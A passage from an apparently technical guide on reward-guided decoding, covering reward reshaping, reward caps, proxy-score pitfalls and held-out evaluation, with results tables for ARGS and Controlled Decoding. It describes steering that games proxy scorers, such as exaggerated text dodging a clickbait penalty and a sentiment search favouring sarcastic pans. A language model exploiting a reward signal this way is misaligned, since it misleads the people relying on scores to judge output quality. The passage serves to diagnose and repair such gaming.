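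A team trying this repair should include acceptable examples of the trait in the training data and start the penalty only above a tolerated level $c$, for example by subtracting $\lambda_{-}\max(0, S - c)$. It should also have people rate the results for both accuracy and appeal, because the penalty is another proxy, and a search can find text that avoids the phrases the clickbait scorer detects but still exaggerates.

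### Rewards on the wrong scale

Sometimes a scorer ranks the right texts higher, but its scores are too close together to outweigh the base model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the base model writes a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user prefers neutral answers, which score 2, while left-leaning ones score 1. At strength 1, steering raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%. If the scores were 3 and 0, the share would be 69%.

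With only two kinds of answer, this is the same as tripling the strength. With more kinds, reshaping differs from changing the strength because it can change the gaps between scores unequally. The researchers treat the choice of scores as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The team commits to a new reward $r(y)$ between 0 and a limit $B$, and the steered model responds with the distribution $\pi_\lambda$ for that reward. The team wants the $r$ that gives the highest average of the original score $s$.

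Raising the reward of one answer makes it more probable and all others less so. The average original score $\bar s$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \bar s}{\partial r(y)} = \lambda\, \pi_\lambda(y)\,\big(s(y) - \bar s\big)$$

This is positive for answers that score above the average and negative for those below it, so the best reward is $B$ for answers above a threshold and 0 for those below. The threshold equals the average original score that the steered system reaches, and it differs from prompt to prompt. In practice, the program estimates the threshold from about ten samples and uses a smooth curve instead of a sharp step.

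The limit $B$ restrains steering, because no answer's odds against another can grow by more than a factor of $e^{\lambda B}$. But the threshold takes the original scores as the truth. In the invented film reviews, the classifier gives 0.2 to lukewarm reviews, 0.7 to sincere praise and 0.9 to sarcastic pans. With $B = 1$, the results are:

| Strength λ | Reward | Sincere praise | Sarcastic pans |
|---|---|---|---|
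| 2 | Original | 45% | 22% |
| 2 | Threshold | 62% | 21% |
| 5 | Original | 48% | 44% |
| 5 | Threshold | 2% | 94% |

At strength 2 the threshold is 0.66, so sincere praise and sarcastic pans get the same reward. Above a strength of about 2.7, the threshold passes 0.7, so sincere praise gets no reward and steering favours only the pans. Reshaping can therefore reduce an error at the top of the score range or make it much worse.

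The researchers applied the smooth version to ARGS and Controlled Decoding. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4 rated the reply from the reshaped reward at least as good as the reply from the original.

| Model and prompts | Method | Average score, original reward | Average score, reshaped reward | At least as good (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | ARGS | 3.23 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
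| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | Controlled Decoding | 3.09 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | ARGS | 3.26 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | Controlled Decoding | 3.10 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, HH-RLHF | ARGS | 1.87 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, SHP | ARGS | 2.97 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

The average scores are again proxy scores. GPT-4's ratings are more independent, but ties count as wins for the reshaped reward. If 20% of comparisons were ties, two equally good systems would each get 60%, so the 59.3% for Llama may not reflect any improvement. The researchers also scored some outputs with a reward model that was not used for steering. Reshaping raised ARGS's score from 3.20 to 3.40 with one pair of models, but only from −4.58 to −4.52 with another.

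The extra computation takes about 0.03 seconds for a 128-token reply with ARGS and adds no time during decoding with Controlled Decoding. An even simpler repair is to cap the reward. In the experiment where GPT-4's ratings of ARGS fell at high strength, capping each token's reward at 5 or 2 lowered the proxy score but gave better ratings than no cap. With the cap at 2, the researchers saw no gaming. The drawback is that all texts above the cap get the same reward, even if some are better. In one Controlled Decoding test, a cap lowered the average score from 3.10 to 2.96.

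### When to stop repairing

After each repair, the team should run the steering again and read the new highest-scoring outputs. The repair worked if the old fault is gone and no new one has appeared. If a new fault appears each time, as Pang and colleagues feared would happen with the tokens their scorer favoured, more training is unlikely to remove every fault the search can find. Lowering the steering strength is then less work than retraining, provided weaker steering still gives more confirmed good outputs than no steering.

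Changing the kind of signal helps when the problem is scoring unfinished text. If the terminal scorer scores finished answers accurately but the running discriminator still scores prefixes poorly after training on them, best-of-n avoids the problem. Backtracking is another option when the final test is reliable. Neither helps if the terminal scorer gives the wrong texts higher scores. If people find no improvement at any steering strength, the team should turn steering off.

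An evaluator is no longer held out once its ratings have supplied new training pairs or it has joined the ensemble. Even if it only helped to choose between repairs, its score for the chosen one will tend to be too high. Suppose a team tries ten repairs that change nothing and has people rate 200 different outputs from each. The repair with the best ratings will look better than it is by up to about 5 percentage points on average, an effect known as the winner's curse. The team should therefore set aside some prompts and an evaluator before the first repair, and use them only on the version it intends to release.
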